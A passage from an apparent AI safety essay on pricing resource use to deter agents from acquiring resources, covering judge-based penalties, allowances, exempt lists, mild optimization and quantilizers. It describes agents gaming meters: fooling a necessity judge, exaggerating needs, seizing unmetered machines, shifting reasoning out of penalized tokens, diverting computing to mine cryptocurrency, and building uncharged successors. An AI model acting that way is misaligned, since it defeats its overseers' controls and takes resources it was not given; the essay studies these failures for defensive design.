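A judge that could tell acquisition from legitimate use even moderately well would make a wide range of prices workable. No flat price works for the earlier example, in which a simulation worth 60 needs 100 units and a seizure of 40 units gains 32. But if the judge wrongly charges for a tenth of the simulation's units and misses a fifth of the seized ones, the simulation pays for 10 units and breaks even at a price of 6. The seizure pays for 32 units and stops being worthwhile above a price of 1. Any price between 1 and 6 therefore deters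 the seizure and keeps the simulation worthwhile.

This assumes that the judge's mistakes don't depend on what the agent does. In Yang and colleagues' method, the judge sees the question, the type of tool and the text the agent typed into the tool, so training will reinforce any wording that gets an unnecessary call past the judge. If the agent learns wording that always works, the judge misses every seized unit and no price deters the seizure.

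The definition of necessity can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to count a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, and to count double-checking as unnecessary. A competent model might read Hausa without help, so a judge following these instructions could penalize the small model in *Translate-R1* for translations it needed.

### Measuring need by human effort

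People's own effort gives an estimate of need that doesn't depend on the agent's performance. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, used it to evaluate agents that book taxi rides, without training any. For each of 58 tasks, people played the part of the agent, and the median numbers of tool calls and messages they used became the task's allowance. An agent's score is

*U* = *S* × 0.88^*t* × 0.78^*d*

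where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *t* is the number of tool calls above the allowance, and *d* is the number of messages to the user above it.

Han and colleagues fitted the penalties for extra messages and extra tool calls to human judgments. Annotators compared pairs of successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the counts. The fitted penalty for an extra message was about twice that for an extra tool call, on a logarithmic scale. A run in which the agent made 18 extra calls while booking a ride to a McDonald's scores about 0.11. Some of those calls were searches for wrong locations, made before the agent used the destination it already had.

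On 75 pairs from tasks outside the fitting set, the score predicted people's choices 78.7% of the time. It was right in 90.6% of the pairs where the runs differed in extra messages. In the 22 pairs where they differed only in tool calls, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and people preferred the run with more calls in half of them. A second annotator agreed with the first on 78.3% of such pairs, which suggests that people weren't simply guessing. Han and colleagues explain that some extra calls are wasted while others check a constraint that matters to the user, such as the travel time to several possible pickup points. A task-specific allowance corrects for the size of the job but can't distinguish the wasted calls from the useful ones.

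As a training reward, this score would never make a completed task worth less than a failure, however many calls it took. That would protect large jobs, but it wouldn't deter an agent from acquiring resources that turn certain failure into success. A developer could instead keep the allowance based on human use and apply an ordinary per-unit charge above it. The agent can't influence this allowance by failing or by exaggerating its needs, but the allowance can only be set for tasks people can do, and people may need very different amounts of a resource than an AI system does.

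### When only the agent knows what it needs

If nobody else can estimate how much of the resource a task needs, the developer may have to ask the agent. Suppose the developer sets the price at 90% of the break-even price implied by the agent's answer. For the simulation worth 60 that needs 100 units, an honest answer leads to a price of 0.54 per unit. If the agent claims to need 200 units, the price falls to 0.27, and the agent saves 27 on the simulation alone.

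Firms face this problem when they divide money among managers who know more about their projects than headquarters does. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of inefficiency. Slack is the excess of what a manager receives over the minimum the job requires. Rationing is withholding funding that would earn more than it cost. The paper shows that the firm's best policy can involve both. The firm requires projects to earn more than its cost of capital, which rules out some profitable ones, and still leaves slack in some of the projects it funds.

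Suppose a project is worth 100 to a firm and costs either 40 or 80, with equal probability. Only the manager knows the cost, and the manager keeps any surplus funding. If the firm is willing to pay 80, the manager always asks for 80 and the firm earns 20. If the firm refuses to pay more than 40, it earns 60 when the cost is low and nothing when it is high, for an average of 30. The firm therefore does better by refusing, even though the expensive project would have earned it 20. It should fund both cases, and let the manager keep the surplus when the cost is low, only if the probability of the high cost is above two-thirds. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) state the general point in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* that turning down a profitable project is sometimes the best way to limit a manager's slack.

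Whether rationing is the only rational outcome depends on the model. Paik and Sen (1995) show in *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* that other outcomes can also be rational when a project depends on both the manager's effort and the firm's capital.

*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv, 1982) studies how headquarters could get managers to reveal what they know. In its model, a division with more resources can produce the same output with less effort from its manager, and headquarters can't observe that effort. When the supply of the resource isn't limited, the best scheme is a schedule of prices. Each manager picks a price, headquarters allocates resources according to the choice, and the manager's pay is a fixed sum minus the cost of those resources at that price. Headquarters doesn't have to trust managers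 to report their needs honestly, because asking for more affects their pay.

The best policy available to an AI developer may involve losing some useful work. If the developer can't verify what a simulation needs, a price that sometimes blocks the simulation may be better than one that allows every exaggerated request. The developer can reduce this loss by getting better information, just as a firm can by auditing costs.

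Developers have an advantage over headquarters here because they can run the same task many times with 50, 100 and 200 units and see where success levels off, provided the agent performs as well as it can in these trials. They can also commit to a rule more easily. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* points out that a high required return or a fixed budget works only if something prevents the firm from expanding the investment afterwards. A training program applies the price it was given, even when a particular refusal looks wasteful.

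An AI system's motive to exaggerate its needs is less certain than a manager's. The budgeting models assume that managers benefit from slack, and Harris, Kriebel and Raviv observe that if managers didn't care how much they received, headquarters could simply ask them what they needed. A trained agent has a similar motive if spare units raise its expected reward, or if stating a larger need lowers the price it faces. Even then, it learns to exaggerate only if it sometimes does so during training and scores better as a result, whereas the models assume that managers work out their best response in advance.

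The largest difference is that headquarters controls what a manager receives, even if the manager pads the budget, whereas an agent can seize spare machines without submitting a request. Pricing based on stated need therefore affects the seizure only if the developer also meters machines it never gave the agent.

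## Charging only some resources: exempt lists, and charges on acquisition instead of use

A developer can also keep a flat price and limit what it applies to. The wing simulation and a theft of spare machines may use the same number of units, but the simulation runs on machines the operators supplied and frees them when it finishes. A charge that depends on where the units came from, or on how long the agent keeps them, could deter the theft without discouraging the simulation. The developer wouldn't have to estimate how much the simulation needs.

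### Using, holding and gaining

A charge on use applies each time a task consumes a unit of a resource. A charge on holding applies for as long as the agent controls the unit, whether or not it is in use. A charge on gain applies once, when the agent takes control of a unit it didn't have before. Gaining, holding and using a token or a tool call are all the same event, but they are separate for machines, money and accounts, which an agent can take once, keep for months and rarely use.

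Suppose ten extra machines would add 1 to an agent's reward on each of its next 50 tasks. They are worth 50 in total, or 5 per machine, so a one-off charge on acquisition has to exceed 5 per machine to deter the agent from taking them. The agent would then turn down a single legitimate job worth 20 that needs ten extra machines, because the charge would be more than 50.

A charge on holding can be much lower. The machines add 1 per task, so a charge of just over 0.1 per unit for each task makes keeping them unprofitable. The job needs its ten machines for only one task, so the charge comes to a little over 1 and the job still goes ahead. An agent that kept the machines for all 50 tasks would be charged the same total under either charge.

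The recurring charge also doesn't depend on how long the agent stays in service. If the machines were useful for 500 tasks instead of 50, the one-off price would have to rise from 5 to 50 per unit, while the charge per task would stay at 0.1.

The next table compares the net rewards of four plans, each involving ten units. The charge is 0.12 per unit per task for use or holding, and 6 per unit for gain.

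| Plan | Charge on use | Charge on holding | Charge on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the units and use them in 50 tasks, adding 1 each time | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Take the units, keep them in reserve for 50 tasks and use them once, adding 20 | 18.8 | −40 | −40 |
| Obtain the units for a one-task job worth 20 | 18.8 | 18.8 | −40 |
| Run a job worth 40 on supplied units for the length of 50 tasks | −20 | −20 | 40 |

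A charge on use does not deter the reserve, because idle machines incur no charge. It also stops the long job, even though the operators supplied the machines for it. A charge on gain allows the long job but stops the short one. A charge on holding handles every plan correctly except the long job, and the developer can fix that by exempting supplied units.

That combination still doesn't distinguish a quick theft from a quick job. If an agent seized ten machines for one task and gained 20, the figures would be the same as in the third row. Timing separates the two kinds of plan only when unwanted acquisitions last longer than legitimate ones. The charge also stops long jobs on machines the agent has to rent itself. At 0.12 per unit per task, a job worth 20 that needs ten rented machines stops being worthwhile after 16 tasks.

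A one-off charge also gives an agent a reason to keep the machines it has acquired, because it gets nothing back for releasing them and would be charged again to recover them. The developer could refund the charge on release, but then an agent that seized machines, used them and returned them before the end of the episode would face no net charge. The artificial needs in Metoyer's tampering experiment have the same property. The reward at each step is the drop in need, so the intermediate changes cancel and the total depends only on the level of need at the start and at the end.

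All these charges can outweigh only the benefits the agent receives during training. If each training episode contains a single task and the machines disappear when it ends, taking ten machines never brings a benefit of more than 1. Training then gives no evidence about what an agent would do if it could keep the machines for 50 tasks.

### A free allowance

Developers can exempt a set quantity of resources instead of a kind of event. Suppose an agent gets 100 free units for a task and is charged 5 for each unit beyond that. In the earlier example, no flat price could both allow a simulation worth 60 that needs 100 units and deter a seizure of 40 units that gains 32. With the allowance, the agent is charged nothing for the simulation, but seizing 40 further units would incur a charge of 200, which exceeds the gain of 32.

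Problems arise when the developer misjudges the size of a job. Suppose a job worth 120 turns out to need 130 units. The last 30 would cost 150, so the agent abandons the job after using its whole allowance. At a flat price of 0.9 with no free units, the same job would have cost 117 and been just worth finishing.

In this example, the developer could have charged less. Any price between 0.8 and 4 for units beyond the allowance deters the seizure and lets the job finish. But a developer who doesn't know what a seizure would gain has a reason to set a steep price. The range of workable prices also shrinks as the misjudgement grows. If the job needed 250 units, it could finish only at a price below 0.8, which is too low to deter the seizure.

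Some training rewards already include allowances of this kind. In *Synthesize and Reward*, a model can make up to 1.5 times as many calls as the reference solution before the efficiency penalty begins, so a task whose reference solution takes four calls has an allowance of six. *LightSearcher* (2025), a method for training search agents, records the fewest tool calls that have led to a good answer to each question so far in training, and penalizes only calls beyond that number. The developer doesn't have to set allowances by hand, but an allowance can only go down, so one lucky answer without a search sets it to zero for that question. OTC had the same problem in the translation experiment.

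Lamb and colleagues directly tested whether the first units should be free. Besides the linear charge described earlier, they trained agents under a rule that charges the same price per unit, but only after the agent has used its budget, *B*. They also tried a steeper charge beyond the budget, and a rule that gives −1 for any overspending. The last column shows how far each rule fell short, on average, of the best method at each budget, measured by the share of tasks solved within budget.

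| Charge within budget | Charge beyond budget | Shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(2*B*) per unit | 1/(2*B*) per unit | 3.75 |
| None | 1/(2*B*) per unit | 14.01 |
| None | 1/*B* per unit at first, then levelling off | 3.82 |
| None | Reward of −1 for any excess | 6.00 |

The free allowance with the gentle charge did worst of the ten rules compared. The charge for going over budget is the same in the first two rows, so the difference probably comes from whether units within the budget are charged. An agent charged for those units has a reason to finish early, which makes it less likely to reach the limit. With a steeper charge beyond the budget, the free allowance did about as well as charging from the first unit.

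The harshest rule did worse than the steep charge. Lamb and colleagues suggest the rule may make agents hesitate near the limit and give up some tasks they could have finished in time, a problem that resembles the abandoned 130-unit job. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per method, so small differences mean little. The measure counts a task finished slightly over budget as a failure, though a developer might be glad to have it finished.

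Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about the incentive to abandon work in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. They trained a controller model that steers a reasoning model step by step and decides when it should stop. They point out that a controller penalized only for going over budget can avoid the penalty by stopping early on unsolved questions. Their reward therefore also penalizes a wrong answer in proportion to the share of the budget left unused.

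Adding this penalty to the 100-unit allowance wouldn't stop the agent from quitting the 130-unit job, because it has already used its full allowance by then. The penalty would also encourage waste. If it has a strength of 0.5, a wrong answer that leaves 80% of the budget unused scores −0.4, while one that uses the whole budget scores 0. An agent that can tell after 20 units that a run will fail would score higher by using the other 80 anyway. This removes the saving from stopping failed runs early, which earlier made an otherwise unworkable price workable.

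### Exempting a result instead of a resource

An exemption can also apply to what an agent achieves. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a penalty on effects in general and then open loopholes for the effects people want. Their AI maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* measures its impact on the world, and *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. They put a ceiling on *u* but none on *R*, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge score.

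To measure *R*, the AI compares the world it expects with the world it would have expected if the attempt to switch it on had failed. Armstrong and Levinstein give this comparison a physical basis by sending the switch-on signal through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of several possible definitions of *R* measures any change in the probabilities of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai.

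A penalty on all effects also covers the useful ones. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that adjusting *μ* would solve this safely, so they propose specific exemptions. The simplest excludes the AI's written output from *R*. The AI can then send a useful message without penalty, but the message itself may be dangerous, and the penalty would not discourage sending it.

A narrower design exempts one checkable result. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand. If noise blocks the switch-on signal, a random choice replaces the recommendation. Later, the developers announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand, so a world in which luck alone leads to an announcement of success is unusual but possible.

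The penalty then compares only worlds in which the developers announce a success, one where the AI picked the winning stock and one where it was picked by chance. The owners get rich in both, so their wealth adds nothing to *R*. If the AI had taken over the stock exchange to make its choice win, the world would differ in many other ways from the one with the chance pick, and those differences would add to *R*. The AI can therefore make a rare good outcome likely, but only by means that leave the rest of the world much as it would be if that outcome had happened by chance.

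A resource price could borrow this idea by charging the agent only for the units it takes beyond what an ordinary program would have used to complete the same simulation. As in the stock example, the developer needs a realistic alternative as a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably possible. There is no such baseline for a job that no existing program could finish.

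### Waste, diversion and the length of the list

Resources inside an allowance or on an exempt machine are free, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. An agent with 100 free units has no reason to stop at 30 if using the other 70 makes its answer even slightly more likely to be right. A low charge inside the allowance reduces this waste. At 0.1 per unit, the 70 extra units cost 7, and the simulation worth 60 still nets 50 after a charge of 10.

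It also matters whether the allowance covers any 100 units or 100 particular ones. If it covers any 100, an agent whose task needs only 2 machines can seize 40 that belong to someone else without being charged, just as it could under a cap of the same size. Exempting only named machines prevents this, because the agent is charged for every machine that isn't on the list, starting with the first.

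An exempt list of machines doesn't control what the agent does with them. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, would have incurred no charge for the computing it diverted if that computing had been on the list. Mining also turns an exempt resource into money, which the agent could use to rent machines that aren't exempt, so a charge on acquisition would have to cover money as well as machines. The developer could instead exempt a machine only while it works on the approved task, but someone would then have to judge what the machine is being used for, which has the same weaknesses as judging each tool call.

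Exempt lists have one clear advantage over lists of charged items. If a developer forgets an entry, the agent is charged for something that should have been free, rather than getting free use of something it should have been charged for. Armstrong and Levinstein make the related point that people can define the good they want from an AI much more clearly than all the harm they want to avoid. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for low-impact AI, also treats overestimating an action's impact as the safer error, because it only makes the agent somewhat less useful.

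That drawback may be hard to see. The wing simulation needs processors, memory, storage, network traffic and perhaps a paid software licence, each in some quantity and for some time. If the list omits storage, the agent may keep fewer results and return a cruder answer without anyone noticing. If the developer broadens the exemption after every such complaint, the protection gradually weakens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

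### Charging an action that has no legitimate use

The opposite approach is to charge only for a few actions that no task requires, such as pressing the reset button in Metoyer's experiment. With no charge for the button, 1 of 20 runs solved the task. At a charge of 0.01, 3 runs solved it, and at charges of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did. The computed threshold of about 0.011 falls between the charges of 0.01 and 0.1.

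Judging by the final results, charging for the button worked as well as removing it. All 20 runs without a button also solved the task, and they learned faster. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 0.90 without the button, 0.82 with a charge of 1, and 0.60 with a charge of 0.1. Charging for the button also worked better than removing the artificial needs, since only 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone.

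The agreement between the threshold and the results is partly a coincidence. The threshold comes from the best policy, for which the button is worth only about 0.012, but the agents that failed behaved very differently. With a free button, their choices were still close to random at the end of training, and they typically pressed the button 39 times per episode. When Metoyer replayed them, they collected about 93% of the 0.75 that any agent could get from its needs.

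For an agent in that position, the button is worth far more than 0.012. At a charge of 0.01, the typical agent pressed 27 times per episode and paid about 0.27, much less than the 0.75 available. At 0.1, the same 27 presses would have cost 2.7. The right price early in training may therefore depend on what an unskilled agent gains from the button, and a price based on a skilled agent's gain would be too low.

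Metoyer suggests that random pressing already keeps the needs low, and that frequent small rewards for relief then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test this explanation. The damage recurred in a second task, where an agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. None of 20 runs solved it with a free button, while all 20 solved it without one, but Metoyer didn't try charging for the button in this task.

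Some actions open to a computing agent are as useless for legitimate work as the button was. It's hard to think of an ordinary task that requires disabling the program that records the agent's usage, so a developer could set a very high charge for that action. Taking control of another machine is different because some legitimate jobs require it.

### Resources the meter doesn't count

Any charge on only some resources also gives an agent a reason to switch to uncharged ones. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, saw this when training models to reason within a token limit. In early versions, they penalized only the tokens in the reasoning block, a marked section where the model works before it answers. The model soon learned to close the block early and continue reasoning in the answer, where tokens were not penalized. The researchers stopped this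 by penalizing the total length.

Substitution can also be what the developer wants. When Lamb and colleagues gave agents a budget of steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 calls to outside apps per step if they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 if they had 32. An agent trained without a charge made about one call per step. The prompts had advised the agents to combine calls, so doing so was good budgeting. If the developer had been counting steps to limit the agents' access to the apps, combining calls would have undermined that limit.

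An old thought experiment applies the same objection to a more capable system. An AI keeps a street corner lit and pays for the resources it uses. It earns money on the stock market, buys a generator and runs its own computing without drawing on the metered supply. If the meter is inside the AI, the AI could have a copy of itself built without the meter.

The developer could respond by charging for every resource the AI directs towards its goal, wherever the resource comes from. The AI would then be charged for stock market profits as soon as it spent them on the generator. Defining "directed towards its goal" in a form a program can apply is hard, but an AI that can plan the scheme must already keep track of which resources serve the scheme. The developer could try to base the charge on that record.

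This makes the charge depend on the AI's own accounts. If a plan hides the copy's spending from the original, that spending isn't charged. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar weakness in their penalty. The AI calculates it from its own probability estimates and might alter it by modifying itself. Naiff and Goel add that an AI could persuade a person to act for it. Bondarenko and colleagues could close their loophole because one counter tracked everything the model wrote, but no single counter covers markets, other people's machines and favours.

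Raising the price doesn't deter an agent from seizing unmetered resources. Suppose an agent can gain 32 by seizing 40 metered machines, or 24 by seizing slower, unmetered ones. Without a charge, it takes the metered machines. At any price above 0.2 per unit, they bring a net reward of less than 24, so it takes the unmetered ones instead. Without that alternative, the price would have to reach 0.8 to make seizing the metered machines unprofitable. The developer would see recorded seizures stop just above 0.2 and could easily conclude that a low price had been enough to deter the agent.

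## Resource prices and mild optimization

An agent that searches hard enough will find whatever the meter doesn't measure. Mild optimization is an attempt to make the agent search less hard by having it stop once it has achieved its goal well enough, instead of pushing its score as high as possible. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of asking a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

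### Mildness, low impact and satisficing

A low-impact AI is not necessarily a mild optimizer. If told to paint a car, it tries to change little else, but it may search through strange plans for ways to bring its measured impact closer to zero. Yudkowsky warns that this search would tend to break any impact measure that has even a subtle flaw. A mild optimizer would accept a fairly low impact, which would put less optimization pressure on the measure.

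Satisficing, which means accepting any result above some threshold, doesn't guarantee mildness either. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but the AI can never be certain that it has succeeded. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, so it may use enormous resources to gain that small increase.

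A better version accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The AI can then stop early but doesn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. A plan in which the AI replaces itself with a maximizer may pass too. Armstrong raised this problem in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which is listed under *Mild Optimization*.

### What a price changes for a maximizer

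Yudkowsky also writes that an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, whatever it expected to achieve, one more unit of energy would get it something it prefers. A resource price can remove that condition, because the agent does better not to use the next unit once that unit adds less to the expected reward than the price *λ*.

The agent is still a maximizer, though, and it searches just as hard for the plan with the highest value minus cost. If a meter rounds each job down to a whole hour, the agent could split a long computation into thousands of 59-minute jobs and pay nothing. Even if the saving were tiny, a maximizer would prefer this plan to an equally valuable one that the meter records correctly. A mild optimizer would probably settle on an ordinary plan before it found the rounding error.

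Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce maximizers, as the translation experiment showed. But training can still find such a flaw by trial and error.

### Bounded and open-ended goals

A price works much better when the goal has a ceiling and the agent is already close to it. Suppose success is worth 1, ten units give a 0.99 chance of it, and a million more units would raise the chance to 0.9999. The extra million add 0.0099, or about 0.00000001 per unit, so any price above that deters the agent from taking them all. A task worth 1 that needs 10,000 units is still worthwhile at any price below 0.0001. The highest workable price is therefore about 10,000 times the lowest.

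Smaller acquisitions are harder to deter. If ten extra units raise the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.995, they add 0.0005 each. Deterring the agent from taking them would require a price above 0.0005 per unit, which would make the 10,000-unit task unprofitable. Still, the ceiling limits the size of a profitable acquisition. The agent can gain at most the remaining 0.01, so at a price of 0.00005 per unit it can't profit from taking more than 200 extra units. The 10,000-unit task still has a net reward of 0.5 at that price.

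The earlier guarantee against large seizures assumed that extra units could add the whole value of a task, so it also ruled out every large useful task. With a bounded goal, the developer only has to outweigh what is still missing. If an agent already succeeds with probability *p*, the price that rules out profitable acquisitions of *a*₀ units or more falls from *V*ₘₐₓ/*a*₀ to

*λ* = (1 − *p*)*V*ₘₐₓ/*a*₀

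This helps little on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds half the time, a price of 0.00005 rules out only seizures of more than 10,000 units.

The ceiling also has to cover everything the agent can be rewarded for. If the agent can keep the million units for a million similar tasks, each unit is worth 0.0099 to it, and a one-off charge per unit higher than that would stop the 10,000-unit task.

With an open-ended goal, a resource price either stops the agent entirely or doesn't limit it at all. Suppose each pink car is worth 1, however many there already are, and each takes 100 units of a resource to paint. The agent paints as many cars as it can reach if the price is below 0.01 per unit, and none if it is above 0.01. No price makes it paint a few cars and stop, because each additional car is worth as much as the first.

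### Building a second agent

An agent can avoid a resource price by creating another agent that isn't charged. The earlier agent, with a 0.99 chance of success and a price of 0.00005 per unit, would be charged 50 for taking the extra million units itself. If it could instead use 20 units to build a second agent that takes the million units without being charged, it would be charged only 0.001 and gain 0.0099. Deterring this would require a price above 0.000495, almost five times the highest price at which the 10,000-unit task is still worth doing.

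The second agent may also optimize as hard as it can. Yudkowsky compares the first agent to a lazy person who builds an AI because that takes less effort than doing the work. He argues that building a hard optimizer shouldn't count as a mild solution, however little effort it takes. But it would count as mild under a resource price that covers only the resources used to build it.

One reply is to keep the agent in a closed system and charge for everything used inside it, including anything a second agent uses. This works as long as neither agent can obtain resources from outside the system, but the price was supposed to prevent agents from doing so.

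Another reply is to charge an agent for whatever its successors use. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, points out how hard it is to decide which thinking to count. The agent should be responsible for thinking it delegates to other machines, but not for all the thinking that people do in future as a result of its actions.

### Charging for time

In 2019 Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed charging for something an agent can't hand to someone else: the time that passes before the job is done. The agent maximizes

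*U*(*T*) − *λT*

where *T* is a finishing time that the agent chooses and *U*(*T*) is a bounded score for the state of the world at that time. The developer doesn't have to know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile. The agent will never choose a time later than (*U*ₘₐₓ − *U*ₘᵢₙ)/*λ*, since the charge would then exceed anything it could gain. With a score between 0 and 1 and a price of 0.01 per hour, it stops within 100 hours.

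Time is much easier to define than impact, which can involve many features of the world. A charge on physical time also applies if the agent delegates, because the clock keeps running while the second agent works. But if the developer's score, *U*, includes what the agent expects to happen after *T*, the agent can build a powerful successor, declare itself finished and let the successor continue. Scoring only what has happened by *T* removes that incentive.

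A more serious problem for deterring acquisition is that charging for time makes extra machines more valuable. Suppose a task takes 100 hours on one machine or one hour on 100 machines. At 0.005 per hour, the agent is charged 0.5 if it uses only its own machine and 0.005 if it seizes 99 others, so seizing them saves it 0.495. Charging for machine-hours would remove this gain, since both plans use 100 machine-hours, but the developer would need to meter every machine.

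The proposal also leaves open what the agent does after *T*. If the agent isn't sure the deadline has passed, it will act as if there is still time, because its actions affect its score only in that case. Linsefors considered rewarding the agent for being switched off, but couldn't find a good definition of "switched off" that didn't rely on human judgement. The agent also still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so the proposal doesn't make the search itself mild.

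### Charging for thought

Kinniment's central idea is that a maximizer has a reason to stop searching if the resource price applies to the search itself. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so its utility function can include the price of that thinking.

Kinniment illustrates this with a slot machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays *c* for each ticket and can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far shows *x*, another ticket is better with probability 1 − *x*, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − *x*)/2. One more ticket therefore adds (1 − *x*)²/2 on average, and the player should stop when

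*x* > 1 − √(2*c*)

If each ticket costs 0.005, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.9, which takes ten tickets on average. If each costs 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.8. If the tickets are plans and the ticket price represents the computing needed to evaluate one, an agent that maximizes net reward will behave like a satisficer.

This mildness might also be more stable than a satisficer's, because a satisficer can rewrite itself as a maximizer and still meet its threshold. Kinniment's agent is already a maximizer and limits its search because searching carries a penalty, so it has no separate rule to discard.

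An agent might avoid the charge by doing its thinking elsewhere for free, but Kinniment argues that even a flawed charge may prevent this for a while. Until the agent finds a way around it, searching for plans incurs the charge, so the agent takes the first plan that is good enough, and that plan usually won't involve avoiding the charge.

Suppose a tenth of all plans are ordinary ones that pass the agent's threshold, and one in 10,000 is an escape that also passes. The agent then chooses an escape about one time in 1,000, so the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 decisions is about 63%. A successful escape ends the charge, so the agent is no longer mild. Kinniment acknowledges that the risk approaches certainty over time if the chance at each step stays constant. A partial escape can also make further ones more likely, since a lower charge on thinking leads to a more thorough search,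 so an agent might change suddenly from mild behaviour to hard optimization.

The trade-off with large tasks arises here too. In practice, it's hard to separate the computing an agent uses to choose a plan from the computing it uses to carry the plan out. A charge on both favours plans that need little computing, and one high enough to shorten the search could rule out the wing simulation. Kinniment suggests choosing tasks that need little computing to carry out, or similar amounts for every plan, but that excludes the work a resource price is most likely to harm.

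Kinniment calls the arguments exploratory and doesn't expect a simple version to produce stable mildness. Length penalties for reasoning models are a crude form of the same charge. They make models stop thinking sooner, but none of the experiments with these penalties tested whether a model that thinks less is also less likely to find a way around the charge.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization by choosing at random among good actions. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates the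 base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

The safety guarantee follows from how the probabilities change. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) is 0 for actions below the cutoff. The actions above it have a combined base probability of *q*, and their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each by *q*. (An action on the cutoff gets whatever is left over.) Therefore

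*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when *q* is 0.01. MIRI adds that no other strategy achieves more expected utility within the same limit on harm.

When *q* is 0.01, a quantilizer gives a plan with a base probability of one in a million a probability of at most one in 10,000. This bound is a useful protection if the plan is to seize a computing cluster, but it also applies to an unusual aircraft wing design, even if that design is harmless and far better than the usual ones. The table gives the highest probability that a quantilizer can assign to three plans, assuming that people run large simulations fairly often.

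| *q* | Large simulation, base probability 1 in 1,000 | Novel wing design, 1 in 1,000,000 | Seizing a cluster, 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Lowering *q* makes rare useful plans and rare harmful ones more likely by the same factor, just as lowering a price makes both more profitable. A quantilizer does have one advantage over a price, in that it doesn't penalize a job for its size. A 5,000-hour simulation can be far more common than a theft that uses one hour. Unlike a count of units, the base distribution contains information about what people normally do with resources.

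The protection therefore depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of their environment, asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also describes how performance seems to improve as the developer adjusts the level of acceptable risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. If the base distribution treats all options as equally likely, strange plans are no longer rare, and the bound gives no particular protection against them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyses.

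Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 makes 20 choices, each between two options that are equally likely in the base distribution, and always picks the one with the higher expected utility. No single choice becomes more than twice as likely, but the probability of the whole sequence rises from about one in a million to certainty. Quantilizing once over complete plans would keep the factor at 2, but the agent would have to consider all 20 steps in advance.

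The bound also applies to delegation. MIRI's summary explains that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true because the bound keeps a rare action rare without giving the agent any motive to stay mild. The bound offers little protection in a software company, where starting a program that optimizes something is routine.

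*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaws, and the robot leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximizers at the intended task in all three cases.

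Quantilizers compared less well with simple imitation of the human players. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, a driving task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee, which requires a limit on how far the flawed reward can underestimate an action's real value, applied only to the pinball game. The trained networks also only approximate the ideal quantilizer, so the results are better evidence about this way of building one than about the guarantee.

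In a companion article, *When to use quantilization*, Carey explains why subtracting a penalty doesn't give the same protection. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions still tends to settle on one action, which may be the one with the hidden harm. Likewise, a resource price can change which plan has the highest net reward, but a maximizer then carries out that plan with certainty.

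### Lowering the gain instead of raising the cost

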